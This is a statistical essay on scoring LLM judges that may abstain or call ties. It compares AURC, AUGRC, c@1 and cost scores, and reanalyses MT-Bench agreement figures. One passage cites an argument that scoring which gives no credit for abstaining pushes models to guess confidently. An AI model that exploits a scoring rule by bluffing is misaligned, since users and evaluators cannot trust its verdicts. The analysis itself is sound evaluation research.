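Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, and the risk-coverage curve shows the pairs for all thresholds. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) traces the curve to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010).

Suppose a judge labels ten cases and gets seven right. The analyst sorts them by the judge's confidence, highest first, and lets the judge answer only the first case, then the first two, and so on:

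| Cases answered | Last verdict added | Coverage | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.5 | 1/5 = 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.6 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.7 | 1/7 = 0.14 | 0.1 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.8 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | right | 0.9 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.2 |
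| 10 | wrong | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0.3 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Accuracy on only the decided cases corresponds to a single point on it. The analyst would report 86% accuracy if this judge abstained on its three least confident cases, and 70% if it abstained on none.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the curve in one number. For a finite list, it is the average of the selective risks, and lower is better. Here it is 0.153. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) points out that if confidence values were random, the expected selective risk would equal the overall error rate at every coverage. AURC would then average 0.30 in this example. If the three errors had the lowest confidence values, AURC would be 0.065. This judge's confidence is therefore informative but far from perfect.

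AURC values from different papers may not be comparable, because there are several ways to compute the area. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/n to 1. For the ten cases above, this method gives almost the same result as the plain average. But if the first and fourth cases swapped places, so that the judge's most confident verdict was wrong, the plain average would be 0.337 and this method would give 0.302.

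The scoring also needs a rule for cases with equal confidence. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group, so the result doesn't depend on how the file is sorted. The rule matters for language models that state their confidence in words or round numbers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of AI systems on hospital records, that the Gemini systems gave only a few distinct confidence values, which limits the thresholds an analyst can choose from.

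AUROC, a simpler measure of ranking, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, show why AUROC can't replace AURC when systems differ in accuracy. They took an image classifier that was right on 95.3% of 10,000 test images and changed 300 of its least confident right answers to wrong ones. The altered classifier is no better than the original at any threshold, but its AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981 because the added errors were easy to detect. Its AURC correctly got worse, by 38%.

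### How much a confident error should count

One problem with AURC is that it gives the most confident errors very heavy weight. In the ten-case list, the error at rank 4 raises selective risk from that rank on, so it contributes (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/10) / 10 = 0.110 to AURC. It would contribute 0.293 at rank 1 and only 0.010 at rank 10. Zhou and colleagues show that, in a large sample, the weight of an error is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence, so the weight has no upper limit. In a test of 1,000 cases, the single most confident error counts about 11 times as much as one at the middle rank.

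Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this is excessive. They require that a score improve whenever accuracy or the ranking improves and the other stays the same, and they show that AURC can violate this. Two judges with ten cases each are enough to see the problem:

| | Ranks of the wrong verdicts | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
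|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1, 8, 10 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.337 | 0.14 |
| Judge B | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.307 | 0.22 |

Judge A is more accurate and its confidence is more informative, but judge B has the better AURC.

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to selective risk, which divides by the number of cases answered. At low coverage that number is small, so one error has a large effect. They propose averaging the generalized risk instead:

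generalized risk = wrong answers given / all cases = selective risk × coverage

Selective risk is the probability that an issued verdict is wrong. Generalized risk is the probability that a case entering the system receives a wrong verdict. Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk for a system with a fixed threshold, because someone who receives a verdict wants to know how far to trust it. To compare systems across all thresholds, they recommend the area under the generalized risk curve, or AUGRC. In the ten-case table, the AUGRC is 0.11, the average of the last column.

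With AUGRC, the weight of an error rises in proportion to its rank, so the most confident error counts only about twice as much as one in the middle. For large samples, AUGRC depends on accuracy and AUROC alone:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Improving either one lowers it. There is also a direct interpretation. If you draw two cases at random, AUGRC is half the probability that both verdicts are wrong or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. (Traub and colleagues omit the "half".)

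To see whether the choice matters in practice, they ranked 13 ways of measuring confidence on six image data sets, resampling each test set 500 times to make the rankings stable. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, AURC favored the method that was less accurate and whose confidence scores ranked its predictions less well. The other method's poor AURC came from a handful of very confident errors among its 446, on images that were ambiguous or mislabeled.

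This last finding is the strongest reason to be careful with AURC when validating LLM judges. Human labels contain mistakes, so a judge's most confident "error" may well be a wrong label. In a validation set of 300 cases, one wrong human label on the judge's most confident verdict adds 0.021 to AURC but only 0.003 to AUGRC.

Luo and colleagues defend the heavy weight on confident verdicts by arguing that these remain in use the longest as an analyst raises the threshold, so errors among them do the most damage. If the analyst accepts only the three most confident verdicts from each of the two judges above, judge B makes no errors and judge A makes one. At 40% coverage they are equal, and above that judge A is better. Judge B has the better AURC because it does better at the lowest coverages. That ranking is reasonable for an analyst who plans to work at those coverages, but most LLM judges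 decide a much larger share of cases.

Luo and colleagues also used AURC as a training signal, fine-tuning language models with a reward that depends on the rank of each answer's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model trained on questions that require combining several facts, this reward gave a better AURC than training for calibration did (0.44 versus 0.51). It also gave higher accuracy on the most confident 10% of answers (66.0% versus 53.5%), but a larger calibration error (0.24 versus 0.05). These results support the claim that a well-calibrated model can be worse at choosing which questions to answer.

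A second experiment is less convincing. Luo and colleagues chose thresholds on medical exam questions to reach 75% accuracy and applied them to new questions. Their model was right on 78.9% of the questions it answered, and the calibrated model on 72.2%. But the two models answered only 3.0% and 1.4% of 1,273 questions, which implies 30 right out of 38 and 13 right out of 18, too few answers to establish a difference. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a good AURC doesn't guarantee useful coverage at any particular error limit, and the low coverage here illustrates that limitation.

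The same applies to any area under a curve. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) gives the example of a method that is better at 50% to 70% coverage but worse at 80%. The method can have the better area and still be the wrong choice for someone who needs 80% coverage. An analyst who knows the intended coverage should compare judges at that coverage.

### Single scores that charge for abstention

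Many judges give only a label, without a confidence value, so there is no curve to draw. Several scores combine right answers, errors and abstentions into one number. On the 80 cases the human decided, the judge's generalized risk is 20/80 = 0.25, and the share it got right is 50/80 = 0.625.

Peñas and Rodrigo (2011) proposed c@1 for question-answering systems that may leave questions blank. It gives each abstention partial credit equal to the share of all cases the system got right:

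c@1 = (right + abstained × right / all) / all = (50 + 10 × 0.625) / 80 = 0.703

SimpleQA (2024), OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of the share right and selective accuracy:

F = 2 × 0.625 × 0.714 / (0.625 + 0.714) = 0.667

This is a different quantity from macro F1, which averages over labels.

All these scores, and Chow's cost as well, turn out to be versions of one formula:

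score = (right + credit × abstained) / all

They differ only in how much credit they give for an abstention. The table below shows that credit and the judge's resulting score. It also shows the scores the judge would get if it guessed at random on the 10 cases it left undecided and got half of them right, and if it answered only its 8 most confident cases and got them all right.

| Score | Credit per abstention | Original judge | Coin flips on the 10 | Only the 8 most confident |
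|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share right | 0 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 0.100 |
| SimpleQA F-score | half the F-score | 0.667 | 0.688 | 0.182 |
| c@1 | the share right | 0.703 | 0.688 | 0.190 |
| 1 − cost, with c = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.713 | 0.688 | 0.730 |
| Selective accuracy | the selective accuracy | 0.714 | 0.688 | 1.000 |
| 1 − generalized risk | 1 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 1.000 |

Excluding the undecided cases, as selective accuracy does, gives the same score as assuming the judge would have been right on 71.4% of them. That figure is too high if those cases were harder than the rest.

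The credit for abstaining also determines when guessing improves the score. If abstaining earns no credit, a guess can only help. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026), a study of LLM judges that check facts, cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues that such scoring encourages models to guess confidently instead of abstaining. The F-score reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. For the judge here, a guess raises the expected F-score if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right, and for any system the break-even point is at most one half. A judge that chooses between "yes" and "no" can therefore raise its expected F-score by guessing at random.

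For c@1, the break-even point in this example is 0.56, so coin flips lower the score. This is slightly below the 0.625 credit for an abstention because a right answer also increases the credit for the remaining abstentions. A weaker judge has a lower break-even point. If it gets less than half of all cases right and rarely abstains, coin flips raise its score too.

A judge can get perfect scores on both selective accuracy and generalized risk by answering only a few easy cases, and a judge that answers nothing has a generalized risk of zero. Neither measure means much without the coverage.

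Only the cost-based score lets the analyst choose how strongly to discourage abstention, and that choice can change whether the judge seems worth using. If an error costs 1 and an abstention costs 0.3, the judge's average cost is (20 + 10 × 0.3) / 80 = 0.288. Sending all 80 cases to a person would cost 0.30 per case, so the judge saves almost nothing. If an abstention costs 0.5, the judge's average cost is 0.313, compared with 0.50 for sending every case to a person, so the judge is clearly worth using.

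### When the human abstains too

Selective prediction normally assumes that each case has a known correct answer and that only the system can abstain, so an abstention may be prudent but is never the correct answer. In judge validation, the human can abstain too. When a judge replies "cannot assess" to a case the human also couldn't assess, that is arguably the best possible reply.

None of the scores above can show this, because they exclude the 20 cases the human left undecided. The risk-coverage curve excludes them too, so 100% coverage on the curve is only 80% of all cases. The curve would look the same even if the judge's most confident verdicts were all on those 20 cases.

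These cases need a measure of their own. The overcommitment rate is the share of cases the human left undecided on which the judge gave a decisive label. In the notation of the three-by-three table, where the first letter is the human's label:

overcommitment rate = (UY + UN) / (UY + UN + UU) = (5 + 5) / 20 = 0.50

Its counterpart is the over-abstention rate, the share of human-decided cases on which the judge abstained. Here it is 10/80 = 0.125, or one minus the judge's coverage of those cases.

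Both rates are necessary because a judge that always abstains has an overcommitment rate of zero. It also helps to compare them with chance. A judge that abstained on a random 20% of cases would have an overcommitment rate of 0.80 and an over-abstention rate of 0.20. The judge here abstains equally often, but both its rates are lower.

Chatrath and colleagues report the two rates for 16 AI systems that answered questions about patient records. Each system could give a verdict of yes, no, "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". The overcommitment rate ranged from 21.3% to 55.3% and the over-abstention rate from 7.3% to 16.5%. Every system had a higher overcommitment rate than over-abstention rate, and Chatrath and colleagues conclude that all of them abstain too rarely.

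A judge whose overcommitment rate is higher than its over-abstention rate doesn't necessarily abstain too rarely, because the two rates have different denominators. The published percentages fit 150 cases with an undecided reference verdict and 600 with a decisive one. Claude Opus 5, with an overcommitment rate of 32.0% and an over-abstention rate of 10.5%, must have abstained on about 102 of the 150 and 63 of the 600. Its total of 165 is more than the 150 in the reference, so its main problem is that it abstains on the wrong cases. MiniMax-M3, with rates of 55.3% and 10.5%, does abstain too rarely, on only about 130 cases. The judge in the three-by-three table is similar to Opus 5. Its overcommitment rate is four times its over-abstention rate, although it and the human each abstain on 20 cases.

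The overcommitment rate also depends on the reference abstentions being correct. In this benchmark, three AI models produced the reference verdicts, and clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 they checked. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also among the 16 systems tested. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest overcommitment rate, but their role in producing the reference may have helped them.

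The reference is more reliable when researchers make the cases undecidable themselves. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) simulates credit checks where some data providers fail to respond. When the missing data are essential, the only correct outcome is to refer the case to a person. A pipeline that ignored whether providers had responded decided 55.1% of 3,582 such cases. After the developers added a layer that checks the evidence and tries to recover what is missing, the figure fell to 6.5%. The benchmark's name for this measure is the silent-decision rate, and it is an overcommitment rate for cases whose correct outcome is known.

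Xu tested whether a confidence threshold, as in selective prediction, reduces overcommitment by a panel of three LLM judges. The panel labelled claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. On 150 claims whose reference label was "conflicting", it chose "supported" or "refuted" 28 times, an overcommitment rate of 18.7%. Its average confidence in these verdicts was 0.90, nearly as high as the 0.93 for correct verdicts on clear claims. A threshold of 0.90 reduced overcommitments from 28 to 16, but it also reduced correct verdicts on 100 clear claims from 78 to 65.

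A judge can have high confidence in the label "refuted" even when the evidence points both ways, and Chow's rule doesn't help in such a case. Asking the judge directly about the evidence works better. Xu tried this with four other judges, scored individually rather than as a panel. In a new conversation, each was asked whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes on 29 of the 44 claims on which it had overcommitted, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 28 of 45. On clear claims that they had labelled correctly, they answered yes only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two judges failed a check on whether the question worked for them, so the result may not generalise.

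An overcommitment rate also depends on the prompt. Xu tested the same four judges on the conflicting claims with two prompts. The rates were 21% to 48% when the prompt explained the "conflicting" label at length and gave three examples of it. They rose to 59% to 64% with a prompt that only listed the four labels. Published overcommitment rates are therefore hard to compare unless the prompts defined the undecided label in the same way.

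### Comparing judges by forced verdicts

Every measure so far rewards or penalizes a judge for abstaining. Choe and colleagues instead compare classifiers by the verdicts they would give if they could not abstain. The two approaches can rank the same judges differently.

Suppose judge C answers 60 of 100 cases and gets 54 right, while judge D answers 90 and gets 72 right. Suppose also that each would get half of its remaining cases right if forced to answer them. Judge C has the higher selective accuracy, 0.90 compared with 0.80, but judge D would get more cases right if both had to answer all 100, 77 compared with 74. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.3 for an abstention, judge C has the lower average penalty, 0.18 compared with 0.21. Judge D has the lower average when the abstention penalty is above 0.4.

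Forced verdicts are the right basis for comparison if the abstentions will not carry over to actual use, for example because the final pipeline requires a label for every case or will use a different threshold. If a person will handle the undecided cases, it doesn't matter how the judge would have decided them, and cost is the better basis.

To compare two classifiers, Choe and colleagues estimate the forced-verdict accuracy of each and build a confidence interval for the difference. If judge A's 97.5% interval runs from 0.80 to 0.90 and judge B's from 0.70 to 0.78, the difference lies between 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 and 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 with at least 95% confidence. This range is wider than necessary because both judges are scored on the same cases, so some of the sampling error cancels out. The intervals Choe and colleagues use remain valid for large samples even if the analyst checks them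 repeatedly as data arrive, so the analyst could stop paying for human labels as soon as the difference is clear.

As with a single classifier, answers must be missing at random, and every kind of case must have some chance of being answered. The simulation by Choe and colleagues satisfies both conditions by design. Each classifier abstains on a random 20% of cases far from its decision boundary. It abstains more often near the boundary but still answers some cases there.

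Barely meeting the second condition is not enough in practice, because the estimate gives extra weight to verdicts on cases the judge was unlikely to answer. If a judge answers only 1 in 50 cases of some kind, each of those answers stands for 50 cases, and a few verdicts can dominate the estimate.

An analyst can often avoid these conditions by running an LLM judge again on the same cases without the option to abstain. The estimate then depends on the assumption that the new prompt doesn't change the judge's other verdicts. Rerunning the judge doesn't help where the annotator left a case undecided, because there is no human label to compare with the forced verdict. Even if both judges decide every case, the analyst can compare them only on the cases the annotator decided.

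## Published data scored with and without the undecided cases

Some published studies report enough numbers to score the same labels with and without the undecided cases. The best known is by Zheng and colleagues, who in 2023 compared GPT-4 with 58 human annotators on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that six chatbots had answered. For each pair of answers, GPT-4 and the annotators chose the better one or declared a tie. Researchers often cite the study for its finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, but that figure leaves out the ties.

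### Two figures for the same judge

Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement between GPT-4 and annotators in two setups. The first includes all votes and counts a GPT-4 verdict as a tie if it flips when the answers swap places. The second includes only non-tie votes. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 66% of 1,343 votes in the first setup and 85% of 859 votes in the second.

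The second set lies entirely within the first, which consists of the non-tie votes plus the ties and the inconsistent verdicts. If every vote counts equally, subtraction therefore gives the agreement on the votes that the second setup drops:

agreements on all votes = 0.66 × 1,343 = 886

agreements on non-tie votes = 0.85 × 859 = 730

agreement on dropped votes = (886 − 730) / (1,343 − 859) = 156 / 484 = 32%

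The published percentages are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 30% to 35%. Every dropped vote has a tie on at least one side, so in all 156 agreements both GPT-4 and the annotator gave a tie. In the other 328 dropped votes, about a quarter of all votes, one gave a tie and the other had a preference.

GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on 32% of the dropped votes, which is not much better than chance. If two raters chose at random among A, B and tie, they would produce nine equally likely pairs of labels. Five of these pairs include a tie, and the raters agree in only one of the five, so random labels would agree on 20% of the dropped votes.

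The same counts show that GPT-4 and the annotators tended to leave the same pairs undecided. Zheng and colleagues don't give separate tie rates for the two sides, but at least one side called a tie in all 484 votes and both did in 156, which makes 484 + 156 = 640 ties in total. However these ties divide between GPT-4 and the annotators, kappa for decided versus undecided is between about 0.3 and 0.4, well above the 0 expected if the two sides' ties were unrelated. Dropping the ties on MT-Bench therefore discards some information about the answers.

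Part of the rise from 66% to 85% could simply reflect that guessing is easier with two options than with three. Zheng and colleagues give the random baselines as 33% and 50%, and both figures can be corrected for them in the same way as kappa:

with ties: (0.66 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.49

without ties: (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

The difference is 0.19 before the correction and 0.21 after it, so easier guessing doesn't explain the rise. (The corrected values assume that all labels are equally common. The real label frequencies would change them somewhat.)

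These calculations don't show how often GPT-4 would agree with the annotators if neither could call a tie. The 32% measures how often both sides had a tie, and they might have agreed much more often on forced verdicts. Without further assumptions, that agreement could be anywhere between 730/1,343 = 54% and (730 + 484)/1,343 = 90%. If it were 50% on the 484 dropped votes, the total would be 72%. Half is correct for votes where GPT-4's verdict flipped and the annotator had a preference. There is no reason to expect exactly half for real ties, and measuring the rate requires an experiment that removes the tie option.

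Even the larger set of votes doesn't include every case annotators found hard to decide. Annotators could skip up to five questions if they were not confident, and they had instructions to use the tie button sparingly. Both rules probably reduced the number of ties they recorded.

### Whether GPT-4 matches people

Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. The published numbers allow a check of this claim under both setups. The last column is derived by the same subtraction as above:

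| Raters | All votes | Non-tie votes | Share of votes kept | Agreement on dropped votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and human, first turn | 66% | 85% | 64% | 32% |
| Human and human, first turn | 63% | 81% | 66% | 27% |
| GPT-4 and human, second turn | 66% | 85% | 65% | 30% |
| Human and human, second turn | 67% | 82% | 67% | 36% |

The claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other mostly holds when ties are included. GPT-4 is then three percentage points above the human figure on the first turn and one point below it on the second, compared with four and three points above without ties. But counting ties lowers the agreement rate from "over 80%" to about two thirds, both between GPT-4 and a person and between two people.

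But a judge can exceed the agreement rate between pairs of humans just by siding with the majority. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three annotators who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human–human agreement is 1/3, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

For this reason, the paper also compares individual votes with the majority vote, which gives an upper limit on how well any judge could do. On the first turn, the limit is 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 scores 66% and 85%, so it falls 15 points short with ties and only 5 points short without them. On the second turn, it falls short by 17 and 6 points. These gaps are approximate because the limits come from a smaller set of votes. Excluding ties barely changes how GPT-4 compares with individual people but makes it look much closer to the best possible judge.

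### When excluding ties makes judges look alike

Exclusion can also hide differences between judges. Zheng and colleagues tested Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, on the same first-turn questions. With ties excluded, it agreed with the annotators on 85% of votes, the same as GPT-4. With ties included, it agreed on 54%, compared with 66% for GPT-4.

The explanation is coverage. Claude and the annotator both had a preference in only 648 of Claude's 1,341 votes (48%), compared with 64% for GPT-4. Claude matched an annotator's preference in 41% of all its votes, and GPT-4 in 54%. Many of Claude's ties were probably verdicts that flipped when the answers were swapped. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of very similar answers, Claude's verdict stayed the same on only 23.8% of pairs, compared with 65.0% for GPT-4.

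The results from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare two anonymous chatbots, follow the same pattern:

| Judge | All votes | Non-tie votes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% |
| Claude-v1 | 53% | 84% |
| Fine-tuned Vicuna-13B | 57% | 86% |

The judges' scores span 11 points with ties and 4 points without. Zheng and colleagues point out that the judges have similar agreement on non-tie votes but GPT-4 decides many more cases. They are less careful about Vicuna-13B, a small open model they trained on Arena votes, which they suggest could match GPT-4 and become a cheap replacement for it. Its score without ties supports this, but with ties it is 7 points behind GPT-4.

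Agreement between two LLM judges changes even more. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 agreed on 94% of first-turn MT-Bench votes when ties were excluded and on 63% when they were included. The 94% figure is based on fewer than half of the votes, so it doesn't justify replacing one judge with the other.

### Two recent validations

A full table of labels allows more than a comparison of two percentages. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, published one for a small validation. They disabled selected attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, and studied how a model's answers then went wrong. An LLM judge sorted the failures into loss of coherence, failure to retrieve information, and "Other". One of the researchers labelled 50 of the same failures without seeing the judge's labels:

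| | Judge: coherence | Judge: retrieval | Judge: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: coherence | 18 | 3 | 2 | 23 |
| Human: retrieval | 0 | 19 | 2 | 21 |
| Human: other | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 24 | 6 | 50 |

"Other" is not an abstention here. The judge's instructions define it as a different kind of failure, such as answering in the wrong language or being cut off, and require a short description. The example still shows what happens to the metrics when an analyst drops a third label:

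| | All three labels | Coherence and retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.925 |
| Kappa | 0.633 | 0.851 |
| Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

Patel and colleagues report accuracy and kappa with and without the undecided cases, and macro F1 can be calculated from their table. Macro F1 rises most when those cases are dropped, because the F1 for "Other" is 0.33 and makes up a third of the average. The judge and human agreed on two of the ten dropped cases.

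They justify the two-label version by noting that their analysis relies on the distinction between coherence and retrieval. "Other" is also much rarer in their main results than in the validation sample, where it makes up 12% of the judge's labels. On the larger of their two benchmarks, it never exceeds 2.3%, so a low score on "Other" is less of a concern there.

But 0.925 is still too favourable for how the paper uses the judge. The main results count every failure that the judge labels as coherence or retrieval, including any that a person would have called "Other". The judge used these two labels 44 times in the validation sample and was right 37 times (84%). The two-label version drops four of the judge's seven mistakes because the human label was "Other". If "Other" had meant "cannot tell", these four would be overcommitments, which a decisive-only metric always leaves out.

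*MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) also reports agreement with and without ties. Its system writes supportive replies to people who describe emotional problems on Reddit, and LLM judges compare these replies with those of other systems. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human evaluators on 64% of comparisons by exact label, which includes ties, and on 74% by which reply was better, leaving ties out. The paper compares these figures with human–human agreement on MT-Bench, which is 63% with ties and 81% without, so the judge matches the human level only when ties are included.

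After correction for random baselines of one third with ties and one half without, GPT-4o-mini's agreement in *MindTailor* is almost the same, at 0.46 and 0.48. The corresponding values for GPT-4 on MT-Bench were 0.49 and 0.70. A rise in raw agreement after excluding ties can therefore mean different things. In *MindTailor*, most of the rise may come from having fewer labels to guess among, but this depends on how common ties were. If they were rare, chance agreement with three labels would be above one third, and the corrected figures would be further apart.

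The comparison with MT-Bench is also limited because human agreement on general chatbot questions is a poor guide to how often people would agree on emotional support, which could be harder or easier to judge. Han and colleagues use the same 0.81 as a reference for agreement between LLM judges, which ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 depending on direction. The judges therefore agree with each other more than GPT-4o-mini agrees with people, but this is weak evidence that any of them is right, since models can share biases.

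### A gap that is only partly due to chance

Accuracy and kappa are comparable only if they are computed on the same cases. This matters for the MT-Bench results of Norman and colleagues, who found a large gap between the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They call the gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to agreement by chance.

Their raw agreement is the exact-match figure, which leaves out human ties. They describe kappa as a comparison with the human labels and list the MT-Bench labels as A, B and tie, but they never state whether kappa keeps the human ties. The numbers suggest that it does. If both statistics covered the same cases, the formula for kappa would give the chance agreement:

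chance agreement = (0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

For the other judges, the same calculation gives chance agreement between 0.66 and 0.72. With two labels, chance agreement of 0.69 would require both raters to favor the same label, each choosing it about 81% of the time. Norman and colleagues describe the MT-Bench labels as balanced, which rules this out. With balanced labels, an accuracy of 0.849 corresponds to a kappa of 0.70 for two labels and 0.77 for three.

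(Their own worked example contains an error on this point. They write that exact-match values of 0.80 to 0.85 correspond to a kappa near 0.48 if chance agreement is one third. The formula gives 0.70 to 0.78.)

The other two benchmarks in the study provide a useful comparison, because humans never declare a tie on them. JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer per pair, and RewardBench has one chosen and one rejected answer. With two balanced labels, kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1, so the gap between accuracy and kappa equals the error rate. The table compares this expected gap with the reported one, averaged over all 21 judges:

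| Benchmark | Human ties | Mean exact match | Expected gap | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | no | 0.912 | 0.088 | 0.102 |
| JudgeBench | no | 0.791 | 0.209 | 0.237 |
| MT-Bench | yes | 0.831 | 0.169 | 0.386 |

On the two benchmarks without ties, chance explains most of the gap. On MT-Bench, the gap is more than twice as large as expected.

Norman and colleagues attribute the differences between benchmarks to label balance, but they get the direction of its effect wrong. They also describe RewardBench as imbalanced, although its labels are balanced too because they randomised which answer came first. The gap is small on RewardBench because the judges make few errors there.

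If kappa does include the ties, and the three labels are equally common, about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap comes from the change of cases. A kappa of 0.511 then corresponds to a raw agreement of 0.511 × 0.667 + 0.333 = 0.67 on all pairs. Adding the human ties therefore lowers agreement from 0.849 to 0.67, and correcting for chance lowers it to 0.511. If Gemini almost never declares a tie, chance agreement would be nearer 0.39, and the two drops would be about 0.15 and 0.19.

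This doesn't undermine Norman and colleagues' recommendation to report kappa. But readers who attribute the whole gap to chance agreement will overestimate the role of chance. They may also expect any kappa on MT-Bench to be near 0.5, when a kappa computed only on the non-tie pairs would probably be near 0.7.

The JudgeBench results contain a further inconsistency. The chance agreement implied by exact match and kappa is 0.51 for Claude Haiku 4.5, as expected for two balanced labels, but 0.77 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (exact match 0.964, kappa 0.841). Both judges labelled the same 350 pairs, and when the reference labels are balanced, chance agreement is one half for any judge that always picks an answer. A likely explanation is that exact match also leaves out some of Gemini's ties or unreadable verdicts, which should have counted as mismatches under the paper's definition. Omitting only about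 5% of pairs would produce the difference.

### The same judges with ties kept

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the ties in a sample of 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted a judge's tie as correct only if the human also declared one. The best result was 71.0% agreement and a kappa of 0.549, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a more elaborate prompt and both answer orders. These two values imply a chance agreement of 0.36, as expected for three fairly balanced labels on the same cases. Agreement is 16 points higher than kappa, about half the smallest gap that Norman and colleagues found on this benchmark.

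All five judges in this study also appear in the one by Norman and colleagues, so their results can be compared directly. The last column shows Soumik's baseline, a single call with a minimal prompt:

| Judge | Norman: exact match, human ties dropped | Norman: kappa | Soumik: agreement, ties kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 | 0.440 | 0.580 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 | 0.465 | 0.650 |
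| GPT-4o | 0.832 | 0.451 | 0.650 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.829 | 0.447 | 0.660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.825 | 0.437 | 0.635 |

Agreement is 17 to 26 points lower when ties are kept. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks first of the five judges when human ties are dropped and last when they are kept. The studies used different prompts and samples, and Soumik's figures have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the treatment of ties may not explain the whole difference. But the kappas from Norman and colleagues also suggest that keeping ties lowers agreement. Converted to raw agreement on three labels, they correspond to about 0.62 to 0.67, close to what Soumik measured for four of the five judges.

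Keeping ties as a label also has disadvantages. Soumik also tested the rule that turns flipped verdicts into ties. On MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right answer, the rule raised agreement for all five judges, by 0.7 to 4.7 points. It lowered agreement for all five on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Every tie on LLMBar is an error, so the rule can make correct verdicts wrong but can't fix wrong ones.

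GPT-4o's agreement on LLMBar fell from 73.4% to 62.3% when flipped verdicts were counted as wrong. The 11.1-point drop came from pairs where its original verdict was correct but flipped. If the original verdict was correct on half of all flipped pairs, about 22% of pairs flipped, and GPT-4o was right on 62.3 of the remaining 78 in every 100, or 80%. A decisive-only metric, which excludes flipped pairs, would therefore probably have shown an improvement.

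So the same verdicts can make the rule appear to lower the score by 11 points or raise it by about 7. Neither result means GPT-4o became better or worse at recognising the right answer. The rule withholds verdicts that were no better than guesses, which helps if a person will review those pairs but hurts if every pair needs an answer.

More consistent verdicts can improve agreement under this rule. With a simple prompt and the swapping rule, Claude Sonnet 4 had ties on 32.8% of MT-Bench pairs and agreed with humans on 58.8%. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria reduced ties to 12.5% and raised agreement to 69.5%. A decisive-only score could miss much of this improvement because it doesn't measure how many more pairs Claude decided.

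### Unreadable scans in cardiology

Medical researchers have studied the same problem with coronary CT angiography, a scan for narrowed arteries in the heart. Calcium deposits can make parts of the image unreadable. In 2012, Schuetz and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *BMJ* on how the treatment of unreadable results affects estimates of the scan's accuracy. They used 26 studies that compared the scan with conventional angiography, an invasive test that serves as the reference. The reference test was almost never unreadable, so nearly all the undecided results came from the CT scan.

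*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed the 26 studies and compared several ways of handling unreadable scans. Counting them as positive lowers specificity, the share of healthy cases that the scan correctly clears. Counting them as negative lowers sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the scan detects. The "intention to diagnose" rule, which counts them all as errors, lowers both.

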